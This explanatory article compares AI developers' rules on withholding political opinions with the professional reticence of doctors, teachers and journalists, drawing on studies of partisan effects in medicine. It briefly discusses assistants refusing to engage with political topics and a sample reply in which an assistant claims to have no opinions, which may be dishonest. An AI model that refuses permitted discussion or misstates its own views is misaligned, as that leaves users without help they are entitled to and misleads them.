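# Why AI Assistants Withhold Political Opinions: The Professional Comparison and the Argument from Scale

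## What are AI assistants told to do when a user asks for their political opinion?

AI assistants, such as the well-known ChatGPT from OpenAI and Claude from Anthropic, are computer programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains political argument of every kind, so the model can write as a socialist or a libertarian on demand. The company that trains the model, its developer, therefore has to decide how the assistant should behave when users ask about politics, particularly when they ask for its own opinion.

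By default, most developers' assistants discuss political subjects without taking a side, unless the user or a deployer (a business that builds a product on the assistant) asks for something else. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researcher Bastiaan Bruinsma observes that most of the companies seem to aim for fairly neutral texts, and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is different. Defenders of this policy mainly make two arguments. One is that good professionals keep their politics to themselves. The other is that a single system talking to millions of people could shift public opinion or make it more uniform.

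### Reticence, refusal and even-handedness

Suppose a user asks whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote. An assistant might respond with a refusal, saying that it cannot discuss politics and offering help with something else.

The assistant might instead explain the dispute and decline to give its own view when the user asks for it, which is called political reticence. A reticent answer can still be unfair, for example if it spends four careful paragraphs on the case for a lower voting age and one weak sentence on the case against.

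Or the assistant might argue the cases for and against letting sixteen-year-olds vote with equal depth, effort and quality, which is what even-handedness means, and then add that on balance it would let them vote. A user who disagreed would object only to that opinion, not to how the assistant had treated their side.

An assistant can withhold its opinion without treating opposing views fairly, and the reverse is also possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to do both, without refusing to discuss the topic. A good reason for withholding an opinion is not necessarily a good reason for refusing to discuss the topic, and evidence that an assistant treats both sides equally well does not settle whether it should also keep its opinion private.

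### OpenAI's rules

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27, 2025, probably covers political questions more fully than any other public specification. OpenAI has revised it at least twice since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the political rules in the December 2025 or August 2026 revisions, though both included small edits that OpenAI did not itemise.

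OpenAI's rules begin by forbidding the assistant to steer users, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and stressing some viewpoints while leaving out others. It also includes refusing to engage with a controversial topic, because OpenAI regards silence as an agenda in itself. OpenAI says it bans steering because forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity.

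An assistant could say what it thinks about a tax or a war when asked, as people often do with friends, without trying to persuade the user. This ban alone therefore does not require it to withhold its opinions. That requirement comes from a separate rule that the assistant should assume an objective point of view by default, which applies differently to different kinds of question. On factual matters, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should follow the evidence. On moral questions, where OpenAI's example is whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide or slavery, it should state clearly that they are wrong.

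The assistant is therefore neutral by default on only some moral questions, and OpenAI has to decide which ones. Its test is whether a question involves any moral ambiguity or "valid opposing perspective". Under this test, the assistant stays neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery. However, many political disputes are partly about whether the opposing view is valid. Many opponents of abortion regard it as a violation of a fundamental right, and many supporters of legal abortion say the same about a ban. Either group may think a balanced answer fails to state the obvious. OpenAI acknowledges that the principle is potentially controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

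The rule also requires a second judgment, because OpenAI asks for the strongest arguments for each position but wants attention in proportion to each position's acceptance and evidential support. Two camps that are about equally large and equally well supported would get equal attention, but where the evidence favours one camp, an assistant that follows OpenAI's wording should give that camp more room.

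The document's clearest example of reticence is about affirmative action, the practice of giving extra consideration to members of under-represented groups in areas such as university admissions and hiring. The user asks whether the assistant believes in it, and OpenAI offers two acceptable answers. In one, the assistant replies "I don't have any opinions on that", offers to present varying perspectives, and asks why the user wants to know. In the other, it calls the topic complex, explains that supporters see affirmative action as a way to correct for historical inequalities while critics see it as discrimination by group identity, and asks for the user's own view. Neither answer gives a verdict, but only the first claims that the assistant has no opinions, and that claim may not be honest. OpenAI also provides a sample reply to a user who demands that the assistant pick a side in a debate,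 in which the assistant flips an imaginary coin and announces the result.

OpenAI summarizes its reasoning by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". This appealing slogan is too broad as an argument, because OpenAI wants an assistant to correct a user who is wrong about the shape of the Earth, and doing so shapes what that user believes. The company seems to mean that an assistant should not shape people's answers to contested questions of value, which is a narrower claim that needs its own justification.

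The public appears to like the principle of objectivity more than some of its applications. OpenAI compared people's rankings of sample answers with rankings that its model GPT-5 Thinking produced from the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity as a principle, but political content was one of the areas where disagreements clustered, along with sexual or graphic material and critiques of pseudoscience.

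### Who can switch the default off

OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules above instructions from deployers (whom it calls developers), and those above instructions from users. The objectivity rule has only "user" authority, so a deployer or a user can replace it.

This default restricts what the assistant presents as its own view, but leaves it free to write one-sided political material for anyone who asks. Someone who asks for an argument that cities should cap buildings at three storeys should get one without a rebuttal. Someone who writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind should get a case for taxes, and OpenAI marks a polite refusal to persuade as a mistake.

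Deployers can go further and have the assistant take a side. In another of OpenAI's examples, a deployer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, which makes the usual neutral answer a violation. When a user asks whether it supports affirmative action, the correct reply is "No", followed by the argument that the practice fights racial discrimination by discriminating on the basis of race.

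OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this design. It calls defaults such as objectivity "anchors for trust and predictability", and only an explicit instruction can override them, which keeps any change of viewpoint visible. This works well when the user gives the instruction, but when the deployer gives it, the user may not know about the change, as OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, and the company is stricter about its own product. In ChatGPT, third-party customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and OpenAI has pledged never to use its own system messages, the standing instructions it adds to conversations, to deliberately compromise objectivity.

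AI models also don't always follow their written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, with another model as the grader, and found that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. That figure covers everything from formatting to safety, so it gives little idea of how well the models follow the political rules. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP, 2026) describes a more direct test by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days of the campaign for the November 2026 US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put election questions to their own accounts, including requests for voting advice. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Tameez (2026), under the same title, reports that only two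 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly endorsed a candidate, according to the AI models that graded them. This result doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers lean in subtler ways.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic published the current version of its model specification, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, the document tries to explain to Claude why it should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version was a list of principles. Its short passage on political opinions, as quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, says that Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Another commentary, *Claude - Silicon Valley version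 of American Dream is talking with you*, quotes Anthropic's request that Claude adopt "norms of professional reticence" about its own opinions on hot-button issues.

Professional reticence goes further than a ban on unsolicited opinions, which would still let Claude answer a user who asks directly. A doctor who follows the professional norm will usually deflect the question even when a patient asks it. The wording also differs slightly from OpenAI's first sample answer, because asking for reticence about Claude's "own personal opinions" leaves open the possibility that Claude has some.

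Anthropic had put similar rules into practice before the new constitution. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, lists guidelines from Claude's system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a position so well that people who hold it would accept the statement as their own. Anthropic calls the broader aim even-handedness and has built a test for it. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, researchers give a model pairs of prompts, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and grade how well it engages with opposing perspectives in each case. They also measure how often the model refuses to answer, so a model cannot score well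 by refusing everything.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets deployers adjust the defaults. According to passages quoted in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* (Mowshowitz, 2026), deployers can expand or restrict Claude's default behaviours within Anthropic's guidelines, and Claude should follow unusual instructions as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them.

### The two rationales and the other motives

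Anthropic's wording already reflects the professional rationale, and OpenAI makes a similar comparison. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) likens the company's models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions. The argument is that doctors and teachers serve people of every political persuasion, who would have reason to trust them less if they also promoted their own political views. An AI assistant serves a public at least as mixed, so by this argument it should show the same restraint.

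The scale rationale starts from the fact that one assistant can give the same opinion to hundreds of millions of people, whereas a doctor who talks politics reaches a few thousand patients at most, and other doctors with other politics offset the effect. An assistant that did this could move average opinion towards one side (a directional shift) or reduce the spread of opinion, whichever way the average moves (homogenisation).

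The Model Spec contains everything needed for this second argument. In it, OpenAI notes the risks of any system with hundreds of millions of users and promises not to allow its models to serve "scaled" manipulation, but it does not explicitly connect these points to the rule about opinions. The philosopher William MacAskill came closer to the general idea when he welcomed Claude's constitution. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, MacAskill says he expects that designing an AI's character will ultimately be like choosing the dispositions of "the whole world's workforce".

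These arguments can fail separately. The professional rationale would apply even to an assistant with only a hundred users, provided that the comparison with a doctor holds. The scale rationale does not depend on that comparison, but it requires evidence that an assistant's stated opinions influence people.

Developers also acknowledge other motives. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, according to the passage in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as a goal of its document as a whole. An assistant that endorsed candidates would annoy roughly half its customers at every election, and Roytburg notes that complaints of bias can become high-profile business risks.

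In July 2025 President Donald Trump added government pressure by signing an executive order, widely known as the "woke AI" order. It bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas" and describes diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. As Axios points out, the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's own position on contested issues, so a company could comply without being even-handed.

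The policy cannot have come from Trump's order, because it existed before the order did. Anthropic says it has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, and OpenAI published its commitment to avoid steering users with an agenda in February 2025. Broader political pressure is harder to rule out, since Axios also reports that technology companies were adjusting their policies to placate Republican critics before Trump signed the order.

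A company's self-interest doesn't show that the policy is wrong. Customers are right to want a clean kitchen even if the restaurant keeps it clean mainly because it fears the inspector. But self-interest does make it less safe to rely on the policy lasting, because a company that stays neutral to please its customers or a government has a reason to stop once they want something else.

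## Why do doctors, teachers and journalists keep their political views private?

Doctors, teachers and journalists work under different rules, which exist for different reasons. Anthropic treats these rules as a single norm when it asks Claude to follow "norms of professional reticence". Most of the rules are narrower than the comparison suggests, and none stops a whole profession from taking political sides.

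### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, has guidance on this in its Code of Medical Ethics. The current text of that guidance, *Political Communications*, says doctors "should refrain from initiating political conversations during the clinical encounter". Before expressing a political view to a patient or the patient's family, a doctor should judge how intrusive the conversation would be and how comfortable the patient is. Doctors may discuss politics only where small talk about social or recreational matters would be acceptable, and never while a serious medical problem is putting the patient under emotional pressure. They must also not let political differences affect the care they give.

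These are mostly rules about who starts the conversation and when. A doctor may well deflect a patient who asks how she is voting, out of tact or habit, but the AMA does not require her to, and she can answer briefly at the end of a routine check-up without breaking any rule. The AMA added the ban on starting the conversation after its 2016 wording, which appears with its background reports in the AMA's *Political Communications* (2022). The current text is a little awkward as a result. It tells doctors not to start political conversations in the consulting room and then advises them on what to consider before starting one.

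The AMA's stated reasons are the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, the patient's vulnerability and the patient's desire for privacy. In a 1998 report, its ethics council warned that political talk could interfere with the relationship, exploit the doctor's medical authority or impose on vulnerable people. Someone waiting for a biopsy result needs the doctor's goodwill and cannot easily leave, so they may pretend to agree with views on taxes that they find offensive. A patient who rightly trusts the doctor about blood pressure may also trust the doctor on a subject the doctor knows no more about than anyone else.

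In Bioethics Today's *Take Two Aspirin and Let Me Tell You What I Think*, an ethicist describes a doctor who ranted about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, while treating him. The ethicist had no complaint about the doctor's technical skill and laughed about the episode afterwards, but it made him wonder about the doctor's judgment. Because the ethicist knew the subject well, he could probably dismiss the rant more easily than a frightened patient could.

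In the same 1998 report, the council treated political conversation with patients as normal and sometimes valuable. The council thought it natural for doctors to seek patients' support for "particular positions, parties, or candidates", and called such attempts part of political freedom and, where health is at stake, part of a doctor's professional responsibility. It wanted doctors to keep up with proposed changes to health law and to give their candid views whenever asked.

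The AMA therefore wants doctors to speak most freely about the political issues they know best. This complicates any comparison with AI assistants, because those issues include abortion, vaccine mandates and health insurance, which are among the most divisive in American politics. In the AMA's *Patients and politics*, the Harvard physician Jerry Avorn argues that telling patients about changes to their insurance coverage could be a core duty of clinicians, since coverage affects what care they can provide. A doctor who did this would be discussing a current political dispute for a medical reason.

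Doctors have almost complete political freedom away from patients. The AMA calls it "laudable" for them to run for office or lobby for a party. According to the AMA's *Political Action by Physicians* (2022), they even have an ethical responsibility to seek changes to laws that harm patients, as long as they do not disrupt care. The American Association for Physician Leadership points out that the AMA itself lobbies heavily and often announces which people and policies it supports or opposes. The profession is openly political, and doctors keep their views private specifically to protect their relationships with patients.

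### Teachers

The rules for schoolteachers vary by country, district and contract. The SCEA's *Educator Rights to Speak Out in the Classroom*, a guide from a US teachers' association, describes contracts that let teachers present controversial issues if the lesson fits the subject and the students' age, and if the teacher is fair and balanced and does not advocate a particular viewpoint. A teacher who mentioned her own opinion without pressing it could arguably meet these conditions. Education Next's *When Teachers Drop Everything to Talk Politics* is stricter. It argues that politics belongs in the classroom but that teachers should keep their own politics out of it, a principle it describes as well established in US court decisions.

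Canadian rules are more permissive. Bruce Maxwell, a professor of education at the University of Montreal, explains in EdCan Network's *Impartiality Without Illusions* that professional codes there do not require teachers to suppress their convictions. He quotes a 2015 ruling in which Canada's Supreme Court held that teachers need not "shed their own beliefs", so long as the information guides the discussion rather than their personal views. The courts do forbid teachers from pressuring students to conform, because students are a captive audience and the teacher has power over them.

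#### Weber's lecture hall

The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic case against promoting political views to a captive audience. *Max Weber's “Science as a Vocation”* (2018) dates his lecture to students in Munich to 7 November 1917. In *Science as a Vocation*, Weber starts by separating the analysis of politics from taking a political stand. Speakers at a political meeting have a duty to take sides, and they use words as weapons to win votes. A professor lecturing on democracy should instead compare its forms, explain how each works and what it leads to, and compare them with undemocratic systems. Students can then take a stand according to their own ideals.

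Weber's first reason why professors should not teach and argue for a political cause in the same room is practical. Students have to attend for the sake of their careers, and nobody present can criticise what the professor says. He considers it irresponsible to exploit this, and finds it rather too convenient to show political courage where possible opponents are "condemned to silence". Professors who want to fight for a cause can do so in the press, at meetings or in associations, where other people can answer them.

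Weber's other reason is that a professor can use scholarship to establish facts, predict the consequences of a policy and show which deeper commitments a political position fits, but not to choose between ultimate values when they conflict. An economist might be able to show students that a tariff will save some jobs and raise prices, but cannot use economics to settle whether the jobs are worth the higher prices. Weber adds that the qualities that make someone an excellent scholar are not the ones that make a political leader.

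This second argument seems weaker than the first as a case for silence. Plumbers have no special authority about values either, yet people rarely mind if they say how they vote. A professor's opinion is different mainly because students may mistake it for expertise and are poorly placed to challenge it. If the professor clearly marked the opinion as personal and gave students time to argue against it, much of Weber's case would no longer apply.

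Weber also asks teachers to do more than keep quiet about their views. He objects to teachers hinting at a political position, and regards letting the facts "speak for themselves" as the most unfair way to promote one. He accepts that some teachers will not entirely eliminate their sympathies, but argues that they still have a duty to try, just as people who make factual mistakes still have a duty to seek the truth. He also wants teachers to confront students with facts that are inconvenient for the students' own party.

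*Freedom in the Classroom*, a report from the American Association of University Professors, describes critics' common complaints that American professors indoctrinate students and fail to present conflicting views fairly. Neither complaint depends on whether students know how the professor votes.

#### Kelly's four stances

Weber was describing lectures, but much school teaching is discussion, and a teacher leading one has more options than preaching or keeping quiet. Kelly (1986), in *Discussing Controversial Issues*, distinguishes four stances a teacher can take. Suppose a class wants to discuss whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote.

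- Under exclusive neutrality, the teacher keeps the issue out of the classroom altogether.
- Under exclusive partiality, the teacher tries to win the class over to one side, either by openly arguing for it or by stacking the materials in its favour.
- Under neutral impartiality, the teacher leads a fair discussion of both sides and declines to give a personal view.
- Under committed impartiality, the teacher leads an equally fair discussion, gives a personal view and encourages the students to disagree with it.

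Teachers who practise exclusive neutrality refuse to discuss controversial issues, while those who practise neutral impartiality discuss them even-handedly without sharing their own views. People who cite teachers as a model for withholding political opinions presumably mean neutral impartiality. But Kelly, whose classification of teachers' options is the best known, concluded that committed impartiality was the most defensible role and wanted teachers to disclose their views.

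Journell (2016), in *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure*, argues that a teacher who states a view and welcomes objections shows students how to hold a conviction while respecting people who reject it. Students who disagree can practise contradicting an authority figure without being punished. Journell also argues that students can allow for a bias they know about, whereas they may mistake a silent teacher's leanings for fact. This last argument assumes that a silent teacher's politics still affect the lessons, which needs separate evidence.

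Journell does not defend every teacher who discloses their political views. He accepts that a North Carolina school district was right to discipline a teacher who got into a shouting match in 2012 with students who were criticising President Barack Obama. But he argues that critics in such cases tend to focus on which beliefs the teacher expressed, when they should focus on whether the teacher tolerated disagreement.

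The main argument for teachers keeping their views private is that they act for the state and hold power over their students, so they have a moral responsibility not to promote their own politics. Journell also quotes the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who feared that students who learn their teacher's position might change their behaviour "in ways of which they are not even aware". Inviting disagreement cannot fully address this worry, because students who do not notice the influence will not think to resist it.

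Most teachers seem to agree with Fish. *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion* (2006) reports that twelve secondary teachers in a rural American county generally rejected Kelly's proposal. Maxwell also describes neutral impartiality as the stance teachers endorse most widely. He attributes their restraint partly to concern for students and partly to fear, since someone can record a single remark and circulate it far beyond the school.

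#### Disclosure as a judgment

The American education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy think teachers should decide case by case whether to share their political views, and that it is a mistake to look for one rule. McAvoy (2017) explains in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* that the decision should depend on the particular class, the research on disclosure and what teachers want their students to learn. She distinguishes sharing a view, which means presenting it as one among many, from advocating it, which means trying to persuade students to adopt it.

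One of McAvoy's examples is Mr. Ford, whose class has spent two weeks studying the right to bear arms. The students are split over whether to bring back a ban on assault rifles, and one of them asks what he thinks. He opposes the ban, but he tells them the decision is theirs and asks each side to make the best case for the other. McAvoy finds this justifiable, but she would also have accepted an honest answer. After two weeks of reading and argument, she doubts that his opinion would easily convert anyone. A more likely risk is that the students would stop debating each other and start debating him, although a thoughtful answer might also have revived a discussion that was losing energy.

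McAvoy is more critical of Ms. Wishner, an economics teacher who remarks in passing that all the indicators show the economy improved under Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they're talking about. Whether the economy improved depends on which indicators and which comparison one chooses, but Ms. Wishner, who probably thinks she has stated a fact, offers no data and leaves no room for disagreement. McAvoy objects that this undermines students' autonomy, their ability to weigh evidence and form their own views. Although Ms. Wishner has never told the class how she votes, she has imposed on them more than Mr. Ford would have by answering the question.

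A third teacher, Ms. Vakil, walks to her classroom during the 2016 presidential campaign in a coat with a Hillary Clinton button, then takes the coat off to teach. McAvoy thinks state schools should not promote one party, because they are public institutions that most children have to attend. Students see Ms. Vakil's button as one opinion among many if other teachers wear a variety of buttons, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have taken a side. The harm from one teacher's disclosure therefore depends partly on what her colleagues disclose, which is close to an argument about scale.

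McAvoy does not want schools to be neutral about everything. She thinks they may teach against racism and sexism, because schools prepare children for democratic life and both undermine political equality. But political parties disagree about what democratic principles require, so teachers have much the same problem that OpenAI has with its list of fundamental rights.

In Hess and McAvoy's study, 79% of 518 high school students agreed that it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions in class, though students who favoured sharing objected strongly to preaching. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that sharing their views would influence students. The students' approval doesn't prove those teachers wrong, because people can welcome an opinion and still be swayed by it, but it does suggest that teachers can share their views without losing the class's trust. McAvoy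 told an interviewer that good political discussions depended less on whether students knew the teacher's view than on whether the teacher had created a "culture of fairness" (Education Week, 2015).

### Journalists

Journalists work under the strictest of these rules, which extend well into their private lives. Under The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2024), staff members may vote, but they may not campaign, endorse candidates, donate to them, wear campaign buttons or run for public office. They should also remember that people may blame them for a bumper sticker on the family car. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) tells AP staff not to declare their views on contentious public issues in any public forum. The Pennsylvania NewsMedia Association, which has adapted AP's rules for other newsrooms, extends the advice to conversations with news sources.

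Journalists' reason for keeping their views private is also different, because readers do not depend on reporters as patients depend on doctors. Readers who dislike a newspaper can cancel it, buy a rival or write an angry letter. The newspaper wants to protect its own reputation for fairness. The New York Times tells staff to do nothing that "might raise questions about their professional neutrality", and warns that a donation could give the false impression that the paper is taking sides. The Associated Press similarly fears for its reputation as an unbiased source. One reporter can damage the reputation of a whole institution, because readers who see the reporter's campaign sign may start to doubt other reporters' stories.

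Some newsrooms also have a legal reason. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Amid Protests and Elections, How Can Journalists Ethically Participate in Politics* explains that nonprofit newsrooms have to be especially careful because US tax law prohibits tax-exempt organisations from taking sides in political campaigns. Almost all newsrooms oppose partisan campaigning by journalists, but their rules on other civic activity vary.

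The rules also depend on the job. A paper from the Society of Professional Journalists describes almost all political activity as off limits for political reporters, but calls those who refuse even to vote "unnecessarily prim". The New York Times gives its opinion writers more freedom because expressing opinions is their job, and its editorial board endorsed Kamala Harris for president in September 2024. Newspapers try to keep reporting and opinion separate, so a newspaper can endorse a candidate while forbidding its reporters to put up lawn signs. The Washington Post has described the separation between its news columns and editorial pages as "solemn and complete".

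#### The view from nowhere

Some critics think that journalists should not try to appear neutral. Jay Rosen, who taught journalism at New York University, calls the ideal of neutrality the "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He argues that reporters who place themselves midway between two parties are asking to be trusted because they have no position, although they do have one, and it affects which stories they choose, whom they quote and where they think the middle lies. The wish to look neutral can also tempt them to report a claim and its denial side by side even when the evidence shows which is true. Rosen would prefer journalists to explain their own perspective and earn trust by showing their evidence.

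Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the written rules. The New York Times lets its staff vote, so it can hardly assume they have no political views, and it asks only that they keep those views private. The harder question in Rosen's argument is why hiding opinions should make anyone more trusting. If a reporter's politics does distort the coverage, hiding it doesn't remove the distortion and makes it harder for readers to notice.

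Defenders of the traditional approach answer that the discipline lies in the reporting itself. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, makes this case in *Journalism's Essential Value*. He recalls a story about one of Donald Trump's own appointees that raised serious concerns about the president's ability to serve. He expected the anger from the right but was surprised by the outrage from the left. For Sulzberger, independent journalism means following the facts regardless of which side they help. The Society of Professional Journalists similarly says that the proof of a reporter's impartiality should be in the performance. This is a good reply to the charge that impartial reporting is impossible, but a weak argument for hiding opinions, because readers could judge a reporter's performance just as well if she had declared her politics.

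News organisations also do not always agree on what counts as an opinion. *The New York Times released new staff social media guidelines* (Benton, 2017) quotes the newspaper's ban on expressing "partisan opinions" on social media. Nieman Journalism Lab, which published that article, has also covered the BBC's reprimand of a presenter who said that a racist comment by Trump had made her furious. The BBC reasoned that audiences should not be able to tell what its journalists personally think, but its director-general later overturned the decision. A ban on political opinions is hard to apply when people disagree about whether condemning racism is a political opinion.

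### The reasons behind the rules

The codes and arguments contain five separate reasons for political reticence, and they do not all require silence.

- Power over a dependent person. Patients need their doctor's help and students need their teacher's approval, so they may feel unable to object to a political opinion. This is a reason not to press views on them, but it has less force when the other person asks, or can easily go elsewhere.
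- A captive audience. Weber's students could neither leave nor reply. His objection would apply even to a visiting lecturer who graded nobody, but it weakens once the audience can argue back or hear an opponent.
- Limits of expertise. People who trust a professional on one subject may give the same weight to an opinion on another. This is a reason to keep expert advice separate from personal values. It is also a reason to speak up about political questions that do fall within the profession's knowledge, as the AMA wants doctors to do.
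- Trust in an institution. One person's declared politics can make the public doubt a whole newspaper or school. This reason can justify silence even about an opinion that would influence nobody, because it concerns how the institution looks. It applies less to people whose role is openly to give opinions, such as editorial writers.
- Respect for the client's own judgment. The textbook chapter *Upholding client autonomy* argues that professionals should give people the information and options they need to direct their own lives. Doctors recommend treatments every day without violating this principle, so it counts against pressure and one-sided information more than against stating an opinion.

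## Does keeping quiet keep a professional's politics out of the work?

Two doctors who never mention politics might still give a patient different advice about guns because their political views differ. Under their codes, professionals should both keep quiet about their opinions and keep those opinions from affecting the treatment, the lesson or the news story. Research on American doctors suggests that keeping quiet often doesn't make the work impartial.

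### Doctors who vote differently

In late 2015 two Yale researchers, the political scientist Eitan Hersh and the psychiatrist Matthew Goldenberg, tested whether doctors' party affiliation predicts how they would treat patients. To learn the doctors' parties without asking, they linked the records of more than 20,000 primary care doctors in 29 states to voter registration files. According to Infectious Disease News' *Physicians’ Political Beliefs May Impact Patient Care* (2016), they then mailed 1,529 of these doctors a survey with no indication that it was about politics. They included many Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practices, since doctors in different practices might see different kinds of patients.

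The doctors read nine short cases about a new patient with no known chronic illness. They used a ten-point scale to rate how serious each problem was and how likely they would be to respond in various ways. According to NEJM Journal Watch, five of the problems were not politically partisan: alcohol abuse, smoking, depression, obesity, and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The other four were politically charged: visiting sex workers, using marijuana regularly, keeping guns in a home with small children, and having had several abortions.

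Hersh and Goldenberg found large party differences on marijuana, guns and abortion, but none of that size on the other six. Neergaard (2016) gives the main figures in *Survey*. Republican doctors were twice as likely as Democrats to say they would discourage the woman from having further abortions, and 64% more likely to say they would discuss marijuana's legal risks. Democratic doctors were 66% more likely to say they would urge parents not to keep guns at home, while Republicans preferred to ask whether the guns were stored safely.

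A patient would probably hear any of this as ordinary medical advice. Asking about gun storage is good practice, and many doctors would say the same of suggesting that a family with toddlers get rid of the gun. But the patient gets different advice depending on the doctor's party, even though neither doctor has expressed a political opinion and both may be unaware of holding one that is relevant.

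Only about 20% of the doctors contacted for the study replied, Democrats more often than Republicans, and the published comparisons used 231 to 233 of them. The researchers left out independents, whose answers might well have fallen in between. They measured what doctors said they would do with imaginary patients, and could not determine what caused the differences. Goldenberg told the Yale Daily News that this was "only one study" and warned against over-interpreting it. The study can show that party differences exist in a profession that discourages political talk. But it did not compare doctors who keep their politics private with doctors who share them, so it cannot show whether the differences would be larger if doctors talked about politics more.

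### Real patients

Studies of actual treatment have produced mixed results. In a reassuring one, described by Harvard Medical School, the physician Anupam Jena and colleagues examined the care of nearly 1.5 million people who had died in hospital or shortly after leaving it. All were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Politicians had fought bitterly over end-of-life care, so it was a fair place to look for political influence. The researchers identified doctors' parties from their political donations and compared doctors within the same hospital. They found no party differences in spending, intensive resuscitation, the use of breathing or feeding tubes, or referral to hospice.

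A later study by Woojin Kim, a political economist at Stanford, did find a difference in Medicare records. *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor's Office* (Gelfand, 2025) reports that Kim used campaign donations to identify the party of about 309,000 doctors and followed their spending from 1999 to 2019. Republican and Democratic doctors at first spent similar amounts per patient, but by 2019 Republicans were spending about 13% more, or $70 per patient per year. Some of this gap arose because the two groups worked in different places and specialties, but a 6% gap remained between doctors in the same specialty and area who were treating the same condition.

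Kim found no sign that Republican doctors were more responsive to profit. He attributes the gap mainly to different beliefs about which care is appropriate, since recent cohorts of Republican doctors gave more treatments that clinical guidelines advise against. They were also more likely to prescribe chemotherapy in the last two weeks of a cancer patient's life, which is hard to reconcile with Jena's finding that a doctor's party made no difference to the care of dying patients. The findings may differ because Kim's gap comes mostly from younger doctors and from elective procedures, where doctors have more discretion. A comparison of doctors of all ages treating dying patients in the same hospital could easily miss it.

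Neither study shows that politics itself changes treatment. Kim is wary of that conclusion and notes that younger Republican and Democratic doctors increasingly train at different medical schools, where they may learn different habits. Doctors who donate to campaigns are also probably more political than their colleagues. The cause may not matter much to patients, however, since a doctor's silence about politics does not help someone who gets pointless chemotherapy.

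### Politics in factual judgments

Abortion and guns involve values, so it isn't very surprising that doctors disagree about them. Doctors might be expected to agree more about whether a drug works. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, tested this by analysing 410 responses from critical care specialists and 882 from members of the public. These specialists treat the most severe cases, and their decisions depend less on what patients want.

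Conservative doctors were about five times as likely as their liberal and moderate colleagues to say they would give a severely ill COVID-19 patient hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump had promoted. Across the beliefs Levin and colleagues measured, ideology divided doctors' answers about three-fifths as much as it divided the public's. Medical expertise seems to have reduced the political divide but not removed it.

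The researchers also tested how people judge evidence. All participants read a summary of the same large clinical trial, which had found no evidence that the drug ivermectin helped against COVID-19. Half saw the drug's real name, and half saw the invented label "GL-22". When the summary named ivermectin, conservatives were more likely than liberals to call the trial uninformative, poorly conducted or biased, and the gap was wider than when it used the invented label. This result is for doctors and the public combined. Among doctors alone, the estimated effect was smaller and the results were inconclusive.

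If the effect is real among doctors, it would be very hard to catch by asking them to keep their political opinions private. A doctor who distrusts a trial because of its political associations will think they are judging the trial's quality, and doctors are supposed to share such judgments with patients.

### Firm beliefs and fair treatment

Some doctors hold strong political or moral views and try to keep them out of their work. Greene, Schmuhl and colleagues (2022) analysed comments that doctors at a Wisconsin academic medical centre added to a survey about abortion in early 2019. Of the 1,357 doctors invited, 913 answered the survey, and 222 used the optional comment box at the end.

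Several of the doctors opposed abortion but said that patients should not have to live by their doctor's beliefs. One had "strong beliefs against abortion" but considered it part of the job to give patients medical facts and options. A Catholic doctor strongly opposed to abortion wrote that patients should know about every option, including abortion, and that doctors should not try to sway them. These doctors treat reticence and impartiality as separate duties. They would keep their opinion to themselves and also give patients information that the opinion might tempt them to leave out.

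Other comments show how a belief could still affect the service. One doctor would tell a patient that abortion was an option and suggest other ways to get a referral, but would not provide a formal one. This doctor's patients might never hear a word against abortion, but they would still have to go elsewhere for the referral.

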